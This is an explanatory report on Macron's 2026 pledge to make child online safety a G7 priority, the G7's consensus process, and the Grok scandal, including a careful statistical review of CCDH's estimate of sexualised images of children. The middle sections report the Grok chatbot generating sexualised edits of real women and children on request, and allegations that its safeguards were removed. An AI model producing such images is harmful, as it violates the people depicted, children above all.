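# Macron's 2026 pledge to protect children from AI and digital abuse, and what the G7 did

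## What is the G7, and what can its chair do?

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of wealthy democracies whose leaders meet once a year to discuss the world economy, security and, increasingly, technology. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The presidency rotates each year, and the country that holds it chairs the group. The chair has a good deal of control over what the members discuss but very little over what they agree to. France held the presidency in 2026, and on 19 February the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that protecting children from "AI and digital abuse" would be one of its priorities.

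### Members, chair and guests

Six countries held the first summit in 1975 at Rambouillet, near Paris, during the economic turmoil after the first oil crisis. Canada joined a year later. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others suspended it for annexing Crimea. The seven members made up about 45 percent of the world economy in 2025, according to *What Does the G7 Do?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

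The European Union takes part in all of the G7's work but is not one of the seven members. The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission represent it at summits. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *The G7* dates the Commission president's attendance from 1977, while the Council on Foreign Relations dates the EU's full participation from 1981. The EU never holds the presidency, which passes among the seven countries in a fixed order (France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada). Each country holds it from January to December. The EU's participation matters for child safety because the Commission enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online platforms, against the largest platforms.

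The G7 has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France’s action in the G7* (2025). The country in the chair therefore hosts the summit, organises the ministerial and technical meetings, provides the resources, chooses the themes and decides which other countries to invite. France split its year in the chair into seven ministerial tracks (foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs) with almost 60 working groups. Its overall priority was to reduce imbalances in the world economy. Children's online safety belonged mainly to the digital track.

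Guest countries can join G7 discussions, but the members adopt the texts. France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to the leaders' summit at Evian in June, and the French Foreign Ministry's *G7* (2026) says they contributed to the preparatory talks from the start of the year. The digital ministers' meeting in Paris on 29 May had the same guests, except that Switzerland replaced Egypt. The agenda in the French government's press kit for that day, *Présidence française du G7* (2026), gave the guests a working breakfast with the members and a half-hour session at 5 p.m., just after the ten minutes set aside for adopting the ministers' declaration. Countries outside the G7 can still endorse a finished document, as South Korea, Australia and South Africa did with a set of G7 internet safety principles in 2021.

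### How a G7 text comes about

The chair proposes a subject and officials negotiate the wording. The leaders' personal representatives, called "sherpas", negotiate the leaders' texts. France's sherpa is by tradition the president's diplomatic adviser. Working groups prepare the ministers' meetings, according to *What is the G7 and how does it operate?*, a guide from Germany's development ministry (BMZ).

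Officials spent months preparing for the 2026 meetings. *The Road to France's 2026 G7 Evian Summit*, a timeline kept by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, lists sherpa meetings at Versailles in January and Aix-en-Provence in March. In the digital track, officials held four two-day working meetings between 24 February and 27 May, with three rounds of online talks in between. The last meeting ended two days before the ministers arrived. The ministers had only seventy minutes to discuss minors online, so officials must have settled nearly all the wording beforehand. The ministers' meeting that day produced the Common Set of Principles, seven principles on a safer digital space for minors, and the leaders issued their own call on the subject at Evian on 17 June.

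G7 members usually decide by consensus, according to G7G20 Documents, an online archive of summit papers. One government can therefore weaken a sentence or block a whole text. This happened at the 2025 summit in Canada. According to Global News, a senior Canadian official said the United States wanted softer language on Russia and Ukraine than the other members proposed, and the group issued no joint statement on the war.

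Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had planned the summit with such quarrels in mind. According to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, he asked the leaders for several short statements on particular subjects instead of one long communiqué that a single dispute could have derailed. The 2026 summit also ended with separate statements and no final communiqué. That format probably helps a narrow subject such as child safety, since the members can agree on it while they disagree about trade or climate. For the same reason, their agreement on protecting children online doesn't show that they agree on how to regulate technology in general.

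### Joint texts and the chair's own

The chair can also publish a statement in its own name. The Global Summitry Project's *G7 Canada 2025, Kananaskis Summit* explains that a chair's summary, unlike a communiqué, does not need the agreement of all the members. In 2025, Canada planned to include in its closing statement the stronger language on Ukraine that the United States had declined to accept.

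A reader can usually tell the two kinds apart by the title and the grammar. The joint declaration that the G7 digital ministers adopted in Paris (G7, 2026) opens with "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers". The G7's *Chair's Summary* (2025) describes the leaders in the third person, saying that they "gathered in Kananaskis".

G7 education ministers met on 19 May 2026 to discuss how schools can help protect minors online. The French G7 presidency's *G7 France* (2026) reports that the ministers "committed" to strengthening schools' role and called for more international cooperation. But the document is headed "Communiqué of the French Presidency", and France prepared it before the ministers met. It is therefore good evidence of what France wanted from the meeting and much weaker evidence of what the other six governments accepted.

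### Why G7 texts bind nobody

The German Health Ministry's *The Group of Seven* states that G7 decisions are not legally binding, so even a text that all seven governments adopt creates no law. A treaty binds states because they formally consent to be bound, and a statute binds companies because a legislature passes it and regulators or courts enforce it. G7 declarations go through neither procedure, and a minister who adopts one gains no new legal powers.

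In the Common Set of Principles, the G7 (2026) ministers "call on" digital services to put the principles into action. They tie several of the principles to "applicable laws" and add that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to carrying them out. A platform that ignored all seven principles would face a penalty only if it also broke a law, such as the DSA or a national criminal code.

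G7 texts can still have effects. The German Health Ministry says many other countries and international organisations are guided by G7 decisions because of the members' combined weight. The French Foreign Ministry lists institutions that grew out of the G7's work, including the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. However, critics cited by the Council on Foreign Relations complain that the group often lacks follow-through.

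### Terms in the G7 texts on children

The ministers and leaders use a few technical terms, mostly without defining them. The digital ministers wrote only that "minors" includes children and adolescents, and set no age limit. In law, the word usually means people under 18.

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video showing the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child, such as a recording of abuse that an offender makes and trades online. It includes material made with AI where the law says so. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a person made or shared without that person's consent, such as private photographs that a man posts of a former partner. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a person made or altered with AI, such as a video of a politician appearing to give a speech that never took place.

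Deepfakes, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) overlap. Not all deepfakes are sexual, and most older NCII and CSAM involved no AI. But if a pupil uses an app to turn a holiday photograph of a 15-year-old classmate into a nude, the result is both a deepfake and NCII, and in many countries it is also CSAM.

Two other terms, age assurance and safety by design, describe remedies. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range. The CADE Project's *G7 digital ministers agree first shared principles on child online safety* notes that it ranges from a simple declaration of age to more technical checks. A website might ask for a date of birth, estimate age from a selfie or check an identity card, and children can get round some of these methods much more easily than others. Safety by design means building protections into a service before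 release instead of adding them after harm has occurred. For example, a social network might make a teenager's new account private from the first login so that strangers cannot message it.

### What the G7 had already promised

The G7 had been making commitments on children online for years before the French presidency. The document its ministers cite most often is the Voluntary Principles to Counter Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published it in March 2020 with two governments outside the G7, Australia and New Zealand, after consulting six leading technology companies.

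Ten of the eleven principles begin with the words "Companies seek to". Companies seek to keep known CSAM off their services, find new material, combat livestreamed abuse and grooming (when an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them), and publish meaningful data on their efforts. One principle covers extra safety measures for children, which may include "considering whether users are children", an early and very mild form of age assurance. The UK government's *Voluntary Principles to Counter Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* describes them all as "entirely voluntary commitments". The US Justice Department likewise presented them as measures that companies "can choose to implement".

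The G7 took up these principles in 2021, under the British presidency. In April its digital ministers agreed a set of internet safety principles. In that text the G7 asked companies to put the protection of children first on any service that children might use, and already spoke of safety by design. An action plan against child sexual exploitation and abuse followed later in the year, in the G7's *Annex 2* (2021). It has four parts:

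- On industry, the governments would together call on companies to endorse the Voluntary Principles, and would work with outside experts to understand how far companies were applying them.
- On domestic rules, they would learn from one another's regulation and cooperate on how companies report abuse.
- On policing, they would share more information, make better use of Interpol and Europol, and support Interpol's database of abuse images.
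- On the rest of the world, they would support international partnerships such as the WeProtect Global Alliance, which brings together governments, companies and charities.

The plan sets no penalties, and its main verbs are "encourage", "share" and "engage". It mentions AI once, as something that might help police investigations.

In December 2023 the interior and security ministers of the G7 warned of "the growing risk of AI-generated child sexual abuse material", partly because large numbers of synthetic images could slow down police trying to identify real victims. The ministers again asked companies to endorse the 2020 principles and suggested steps such as blocking certain features by default for child users. In November 2025 they repeated their concern about AI-generated material and called on companies to adopt technology to detect and remove abuse material, according to Digital Policy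 Alert, a database of digital regulation. G7 governments had therefore identified AI-made abuse images as a problem more than two years before Macron spoke in Delhi, and throughout that time they responded by asking companies to act voluntarily.

In their declaration at Trieste in June 2024, the G7 (2024) education ministers pledged to promote values in schools that counter bullying and cyberbullying. They acknowledged a need to strengthen pupils' and teachers' digital skills and media literacy so that both could use digital tools, including AI, safely and responsibly. They also wanted schools to consider privacy and security when buying educational technology. These passages are a small part of a declaration mostly about teaching, skills and the labour market, and none of them calls for action by social media companies.

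### France's four digital priorities

On 3 February 2026 the French economy and digital ministers presented their plans for the year. The French Economy Ministry's *Présidence française du G7* (2026), the press kit for the event, lists four priorities for the digital track:

- Safe AI for the common good, including joint work on comparing tools that detect AI-generated content.
- Faster adoption of AI in the economy, with a shared understanding of what counts as open-source AI and a self-assessment tool for small firms.
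- A digital sector that is both resilient and sustainable, with attention to its use of energy, water and metals.
- The protection of minors online.

Under the last of these, the ministry wanted the G7 to agree on principles that define a safe digital environment for minors. Its examples were protective settings for privacy and security, features that reduce the risk of addiction, and age checks or easy-to-use parental controls. It also planned an action plan to turn the principles into practical cooperation between G7 countries, and was considering a scientific platform to assess the risks minors face online.

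Macron gave the Delhi speech sixteen days later, so child protection was already on France's G7 agenda when he announced it there. The February plan tied the issue to AI much less closely than the speech did. The ministry did not mention chatbots, deepfakes or sexual images when it discussed minors. It raised the malicious use of AI under the first priority, but without mentioning children.

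## What did Grok do, and how many images of children did it produce?

The Grok scandal was a month old when the French economy ministry presented that plan. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok and at the time also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress real women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The claim that it produced "tens of thousands" of sexualised images of children is based on an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. CCDH found 101 such images in a sample of 20,000 and calculated that there were about 23,000 in total over eleven days.

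### From launch to restrictions

Grok has an account on X. Any user can mention it beneath a post to ask a question or request an image, and it replies publicly. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the feature for editing photographs to 29 December. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter were requests for an image. Nearly all the posts were replies, and in 97.5 percent of cases the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. People could therefore have Grok alter a stranger's photograph and post the result beneath it, where the stranger could see it.

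On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature surged. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), put Grok's output at 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Some of the women pictured were actresses or influencers, but others appeared to be ordinary users. Tools for making fake nudes were already in use, but on a smaller scale. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023.

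The children included a girl who had posted a selfie before school, and four child actors. Most of the cases Bouchaud found involved teenagers, nearly all of them girls, who had posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request to Grok. Other users, mostly men, then asked in the comments for degrading or sexual versions, and Grok produced them. A few images showed children who looked younger than five.

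X's first response was a warning from its Safety account in early January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), which drew on a Deutsche Welle report. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, posted that engagement on X had reached its highest level ever, without mentioning the images.

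X changed the feature itself in two steps:

- On 8 January (9 January in some reports) it limited Grok's image tools on X to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but Futurism noted that subscribers could still undress people.
- On 14 January it stopped everyone from using Grok's X account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against CSAM, linked the app to sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator. A coalition of 28 campaign groups asked Apple and Google to remove Grok from their app stores. Both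 companies' policies prohibit such apps, but neither had removed Grok by 22 January, when Engadget published *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

Several countries banned Grok in response, according to SpaceDaily. In June, five months after X announced its restrictions, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-made images of well-known women were still on the platform.

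### How CCDH reached 23,000

CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted publicly on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to help sort the sample. Its definition of a sexualised image was broad, covering any photorealistic picture that showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids.

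CCDH counted an image as showing a child if the person was "clearly under the age of 18", although its results table labels the group "likely children". CCDH did not examine the users' requests or the original photographs, so it must have judged age mainly from appearance, which is hard to do with teenagers.

The Decoder, a German technology news site, reproduced the figures in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Of the 20,000 images, 12,995 were sexualised, and 101 of those showed likely children. The scaling takes two steps:

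- 101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.505 percent of the sample.
- 0.505 percent of about 4.62 million images = about 23,300.

CCDH published an estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children. Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X. The same method gives about three million sexualised images of people of all ages.

The figure of 23,338 is much less precise than it looks. Even if every image was sorted correctly, another random sample of the same size could easily have contained 85 or 115 images of children instead of 101. The 95 percent margin for that count is roughly 81 to 121, which corresponds to 19,000 to 28,000 images on X. The estimate for all sexualised images is much more precise because it is based on almost 13,000 examples. Its sampling margin is about 30,000 either way, on a total of three million.

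Sorting errors could affect the estimate more than chance. If CCDH had wrongly counted 20 of its 20,000 images as sexualised pictures of children, the correct estimate would be about 4,600 lower. Twenty mistakes in the other direction, such as taking a 16-year-old for an adult, would raise it by the same amount.

CCDH could not tell which images were edited photographs and which Grok had generated from a text prompt, whether a photograph was already sexualised before Grok edited it, or whether the person had consented. Swimwear was enough for an image to count, so the total includes pictures that may not meet a legal definition of CSAM. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), the law scholar Suzanne Vergnolle writes of "at least 23,000" CSAM images. The evidence does not support this, because CCDH's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and it counts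 sexualised images by CCDH's own definition.

But CCDH counted only what Grok posted publicly on X during those eleven days. It left out the app, the website and everything users made later. The total for all of Grok's services was probably higher, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much higher.

On 15 January, a day after X's second restriction, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X. Even after X removed a post, people could open the image through its direct web address.

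### Other counts, and Musk's denial

Two other teams analysed large sets of Grok's images.

| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What they measured | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal attire |
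| Share of images | 65 percent | At least 41 percent | 53 percent |
| Sexualised images of children | 101 | No figure | 30, girls and young women only |

Their results agree fairly well on scale. The New York Times figure is lower partly because it counts only images of women and the reporters used a cautious method. They used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Applying the share they found to all 4.4 million images gives at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

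Bouchaud's is the only comparable check on CCDH's figure for children, and it suggests a lower number. Google's Gemini model classified 2 percent of the images, about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud then reviewed those by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, which is 0.15 percent of the sample and less than a third of CCDH's share. At that rate, CCDH's total of 4.62 million images would include about 7,000 such images.

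There are good reasons not to treat 7,000 as a rival estimate: most of Bouchaud's images came from before the surge that followed Musk's post, the count leaves out boys, and Bouchaud does not claim that the findings apply beyond the images collected. Still, the gap shows how much the answer depends on the dates and on what counts as a sexualised child. The evidence strongly supports a total of thousands of sexualised images of children. A total in the tens of thousands is plausible, but it depends on CCDH's estimate alone.

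Outsiders would find it hard to settle the matter because X holds the requests and original photographs that CCDH lacked. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated systems, from researching non-consensual sexual images on the platform.

Musk replied that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This does not contradict CCDH's count, which included children in underwear and swimwear. Musk gave no alternative figure, and neither X nor xAI answered the New York Times's request for comment. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over its research into hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January 2026.

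### The UNICEF and Interpol study

UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse*, a statement issued on 4 February 2026, gives a much larger number. It comes from a study of 11 countries that UNICEF carried out with Interpol and ECPAT, a network of groups working against the sexual exploitation of children. At least 1.2 million children in those countries disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this was 1 child in 25.

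The study counted children who reported being victims, while CCDH counted images on one platform. The study's total of 1.2 million is presumably projected from a survey, since the researchers cannot have interviewed that many victims. Self-reports can also be wrong, because a child may never learn that a deepfake exists or may suspect one exists when it doesn't.

The figure covers deepfakes made with any tool over a whole year. Grok can account for little of it, because X's editing feature was only five weeks old when UNICEF published the statement. The study shows that the problem was already widespread before Grok made it so visible.

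### The criminal case in Paris

French prosecutors were among the first to act. Two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Eric Bothorel, reported the deepfakes to them on 2 January. The prosecutors added the complaint to an existing investigation of X and noted that the offence carries two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

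On 3 February, the same day that French ministers presented their G7 digital priorities, police searched X's Paris office with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) lists other suspicions in the case, including that X boosted far-right content and Grok posted Holocaust denial. In March, prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.

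Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that they passed the case to investigating judges on 7 May. They asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies (X.AI Holdings, X Corp and xAI) under formal investigation. French judges take this step when they have serious evidence against a suspect, before any decision to hold a trial. If the suspects refuse to attend, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

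The judges had apparently not done so by late August. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, reported then that Johanna Brousse, head of the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation.

### Regulators in Brussels, Dublin and London

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X in early 2026 under the DSA, which requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the serious risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. She argues that they should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a closely related system.

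Vergnolle also found that X's reports treated protecting minors mainly as a matter of age assurance and children's access to the platform. One report classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Age checks would have done little to protect a girl whose photograph an adult had altered with Grok, because she was not the one using it.

The Commission had still not decided the case when Vergnolle's article appeared on 3 December 2026. Lecourrier.vn's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the EU fined X €120 million in late 2025 and accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026. That fine came before the Grok scandal and concerned earlier breaches.

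Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X under EU privacy law. Its most recent action on Grok began in November, when it asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that Grok Bot, X's AI agent, had gathered. X confirmed that it had paused the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. On 4 December the commission published the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), about its talks with several technology companies. Neither step settles whether X broke privacy law over the sexualised images.

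The UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. When X announced its second restriction, Ofcom (2026) called it "a welcome development" but kept the case open. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British privacy law, started its own investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to concentrate on illegal content, setting aside X's specific duties towards child users. While gathering evidence, it had found that accounts without a verified adult user could sometimes open pornography on X that should have been behind an age check. X had fixed this, and Ofcom said the fault was not directly connected to the Grok reports. The case still covers child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, so it still concerns the children in Grok's images.

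Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open. Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which would set out any breach it believes it has found. X could reply to such a notice before Ofcom made a final decision. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to order X blocked in the UK.

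### Lawsuits in the United States

The main question in the American cases is whether to blame the people who asked for the images or the company that built the tool. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make CSAM. This was the company's first suit against a user, according to *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026). At the time, xAI was defending itself against suits that blamed the company. In one complaint that Vergnolle cites, the plaintiffs allege that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails". Plaintiffs in another suit, from September, accuse xAI of training Grok on CSAM.

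The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon also sued on 23 November, filing separate but similar suits under their states' consumer protection laws. The defendants are X, SpaceX (which had bought xAI in February) and SpaceX's AI subsidiary, SpaceXSI (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a product that was behind its rivals, and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. He says weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". Internal documents reported by the Washington Post, and also cited by Vergnolle, suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

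The two states also criticise how xAI reported abuse. US companies send reports of suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to the complaints, xAI sent tens of thousands of reports, but 90 percent had too little information for the center to act on. This detail comes from Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), an automated French summary of a Wired article, so it needs some caution. These hotline reports do not confirm CCDH's estimate of the number of images.

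SpaceXSI replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated. It said it had promptly tightened its protections once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and it called for the prosecution of people who try to make such images.

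## What did Macron promise in Delhi?

In Delhi, Macron promised that France would make protecting children one of its G7 priorities, and he invited other countries to join a coalition for the same purpose. The only specific measure he mentioned was a French plan to ban social networks for children under 15. He did not say what he wanted the other six G7 members to do. He also did not mention Grok, although he spoke five weeks after X restricted Grok's image tools for the second time and sixteen days after police searched X's Paris office.

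### The passage on children

Britain, South Korea and France had hosted the earlier summits. *India AI summit* (Kapoor, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, describes how a modest meeting about using AI safely had grown into a general trade fair. Macron likewise spent most of his seventeen-minute speech on investment, engineers and how France and India could avoid depending on American or Chinese technology. About 190 of the speech's roughly 2,100 words were about children.

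The fullest record of the speech is a transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). Speech-recognition software seems to have produced it, since it calls the French AI company Mistral "MIPAL" and has "racism dividing" where Rediff's *Macron calls for India-France push on responsible AI* (2026) has "rather than dividing". The lines about children are more reliable, because several news organisations quoted them in nearly the same words. The main difference is that Bloomberg's *Macron Says Social Media Curbs for Youth Will Be G-7 Priority* (2026) gives "AI and digital-related abuse" instead of the transcript's "AI and digital abuse".

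Macron made four points:

- One of France's G7 priorities would be "children's protection against AI and digital abuse".
- Children should not be exposed online to "what is legally forbidden in the real world". Platforms, governments and regulators should work together to make the internet and social media safe.
- France was "embarking on a process to ban social networks" for children under 15.
- Several European countries shared this aim, and he named Greece and Spain. He told the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, "you will join this club", and spoke of a new "coalition of willings" to protect children and teenagers.

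The principle about the real world is the easiest of these to agree with. A shop has to check a customer's age before selling pornography, so a website that offers it should arguably do so too. But the principle doesn't justify a ban on social networks, although Macron introduced the ban with the words "This is why". No law forbids a 14-year-old to chat with friends or look at their holiday photographs. Because the ban would stop children from doing many things online that are legal offline, it needs a different argument, such as that the services themselves are harmful. Regulators in Europe were already making that claim, according to China Daily's *Macron says social media curbs for youth will be G-7 priority* (2026).

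### What the pledge left out

Macron announced no G7 measure, deadline or penalty. He said France stood ready to take "all necessary actions", but did not say what they were or who would decide they were necessary. He also did not say France would ask the G7 to adopt an age limit. According to Bloomberg's headline, which China Daily also used, social media curbs would be a G7 priority, but in the transcript the priority is protecting children, and the curbs are French policy.

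Macron promised only to make protecting children from AI and digital abuse a priority for the G7, which the country chairing the group can do almost by itself. He did not promise a G7 ban, so the absence of one would not mean he had broken his word.

The coalition was separate from the G7, and Greece, Spain and India are not G7 members. A coalition can go ahead without countries that object, whereas the G7 usually needs all seven members to agree. At least one member, the United States, was likely to object to a ban. It had criticised social media bans for minors, as Bloomberg's *Macron Says Social Media’s Free Speech Arguments Are ‘Bullshit’* (2026) noted the day before the speech. Macron may have had this in mind when he looked for partners elsewhere, though he did not give it as a reason.

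### Did Macron mean Grok?

The words "Grok" and "X" do not appear in the transcript. The press connected them to the pledge, above all in a Guardian article that the Irish Examiner reprinted as *Macron defends EU AI rules and vows crackdown on child ‘digital abuse’*. The Guardian wrote that Macron had called for tougher safeguards "after global outrage" over Grok's sexualised images of children. Kapoor likewise mentioned the pledge alongside news of an EU privacy investigation into X over Grok.

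Seven weeks earlier, on 2 January, the French government had accused the chatbot Grok of generating "clearly illegal" sexual content without people's consent and flagged the matter as a possible breach of EU law, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Macron himself does not seem to have named Grok or X, either in January or during the India visit.

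Macron did attack social media companies twice that week. In New Delhi on 18 February, he said that free speech was "pure bullshit" if nobody knew how an algorithm had guided them to it, "especially when it is guided from one hate speech to another". The Washington Examiner's headline, *Macron calls free speech ‘pure bulls***’ while blasting tech company executives*, left out that condition. Asked about the remark the next day, he said he believed in free speech "based on respect and transparency". He complained about people who defend it while running biased, opaque algorithms "with their own political agenda", according to IANS's *French President Macron blasts critics, calls for equal, reciprocal free speech* (2026).

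Macron was talking about how platforms spread hate speech and racism, which is a different problem from sexual images of children, though many listeners probably thought of Musk.

The Guardian's reading is still reasonable, because Macron must have known that his audience would think of Grok when he spoke about AI and the abuse of children in February 2026. It is harder to show that Grok caused the pledge. France's G7 plan of 3 February already covered minors but did not link them to AI, even though the Grok scandal was well under way by then. Macron may have added AI simply because he was speaking at a summit about it.

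### What "digital abuse" covers

Macron did not define the phrase. It could cover at least four kinds of harm, and they call for different remedies.

- **Sexual images.** Someone uses an AI tool to make a sexual picture of a child. The main remedies are criminal law, safeguards in the tool and fast removal of the images.
- **Harmful content.** A child comes across pornography, violence or hatred. Platforms can remove what is illegal and use age assurance to keep children away from material that is legal only for adults.
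- **Compulsive design.** A service keeps a child scrolling late into the night, even if every video is harmless. Removing content would not help, so the company has to change the design. In a text on minors later in the year, the G7 (2026) raised "compulsive and habit-forming behaviours" as a concern and said that recommendation systems should favour content suited to a user's age.
- **Chatbots.** A chatbot poses as a child's friend, or responds badly when a child talks about suicide. Companies can test for this before release and can have the chatbot direct a child in distress to a person who can help.

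The French ban would do most to protect younger children from harmful content and compulsive design, because it would keep them off the services where they encounter both. It would do much less to prevent sexual images of children, because an adult can make these by altering a photograph from a school website or a parent's account.

A ban on social networks would not cover most chatbots either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in the audience in Delhi. According to the Irish Examiner, his company was facing a lawsuit from the parents and relatives of Adam Raine, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before killing himself at 16. The French ban would not have applied in his case, because he was too old and ChatGPT is not a social network.

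Macron had promised to protect children from "AI and digital abuse", but the one measure he described had little to do with AI. He addressed AI more directly in November, when he told the French newspaper Les Echos that if some uses of AI put children at risk, "il faut l'interdire" (they must be banned). *Chatbots, jouets connectés* (Loupia, 2026) connects the remark with chatbots and internet-connected toys.

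### The argument with Washington

Macron made his child-protection pledge during a dispute about AI regulation. The day before, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser, had criticised the EU's AI Act, which sets rules for AI systems according to the risks they pose. According to the Irish Examiner, Krishnan promised to keep ranting about laws that did not help "an entrepreneur who wants to build innovative technology".

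The argument behind this is serious. A start-up with ten employees is less able than Google to afford the cost of complying with a complicated law. If the rules are heavy enough, some useful products will never be built, and nobody will notice they are missing. The large companies that regulators worry about most may even gain, because they lose potential competitors.

Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation and heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a broader case. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) recalled that Vice President JD Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the discussion of AI "from safety to opportunity". On 20 February, the day after Macron's speech, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He argued that AI could not bring a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised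 control", as quoted in New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*.

Macron answered the American criticism without naming anyone. He said "some misinformed friends" were wrong to think Europe was "blindly focused on regulation". He called Europe a place for innovation and investment that was also a "safe space", and said that "safe spaces win in the long run". He cited as evidence more than 1,100 French AI start-ups, 200 billion euros in European commitments, and Mistral, which he valued at 12 billion euros. He also said Europe was showing that it could protect people's data and still build a competitive industry.

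His figures show that companies still invest in Europe under European rules, but not that the rules help, or how much more the companies would invest without them. Macron also gave no reason why safety should win in the long run, beyond saying "I'm sure of that". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later gave one in Geneva, arguing that people trust aviation and medicine because governments and others held the makers to account. On that view, rules can create the trust that a new technology needs before people will use it widely.

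Krishnan's test measures a law only by its effect on the person building the product. It leaves out the children whose photographs X users gave to Grok, many of whom had not chosen to use its editing feature. A law can be a nuisance to an entrepreneur and still be worth having if it prevents enough harm to people like them.

The two sides were also partly talking about different laws. Krishnan attacked the AI Act, while Macron's passage on children concerned illegal content and social networks. A government can think the AI Act too burdensome and still want to punish people who make sexual images of children, so the G7 could still agree on some kinds of child protection. Agreeing on social media bans was harder because Washington objected to them directly.

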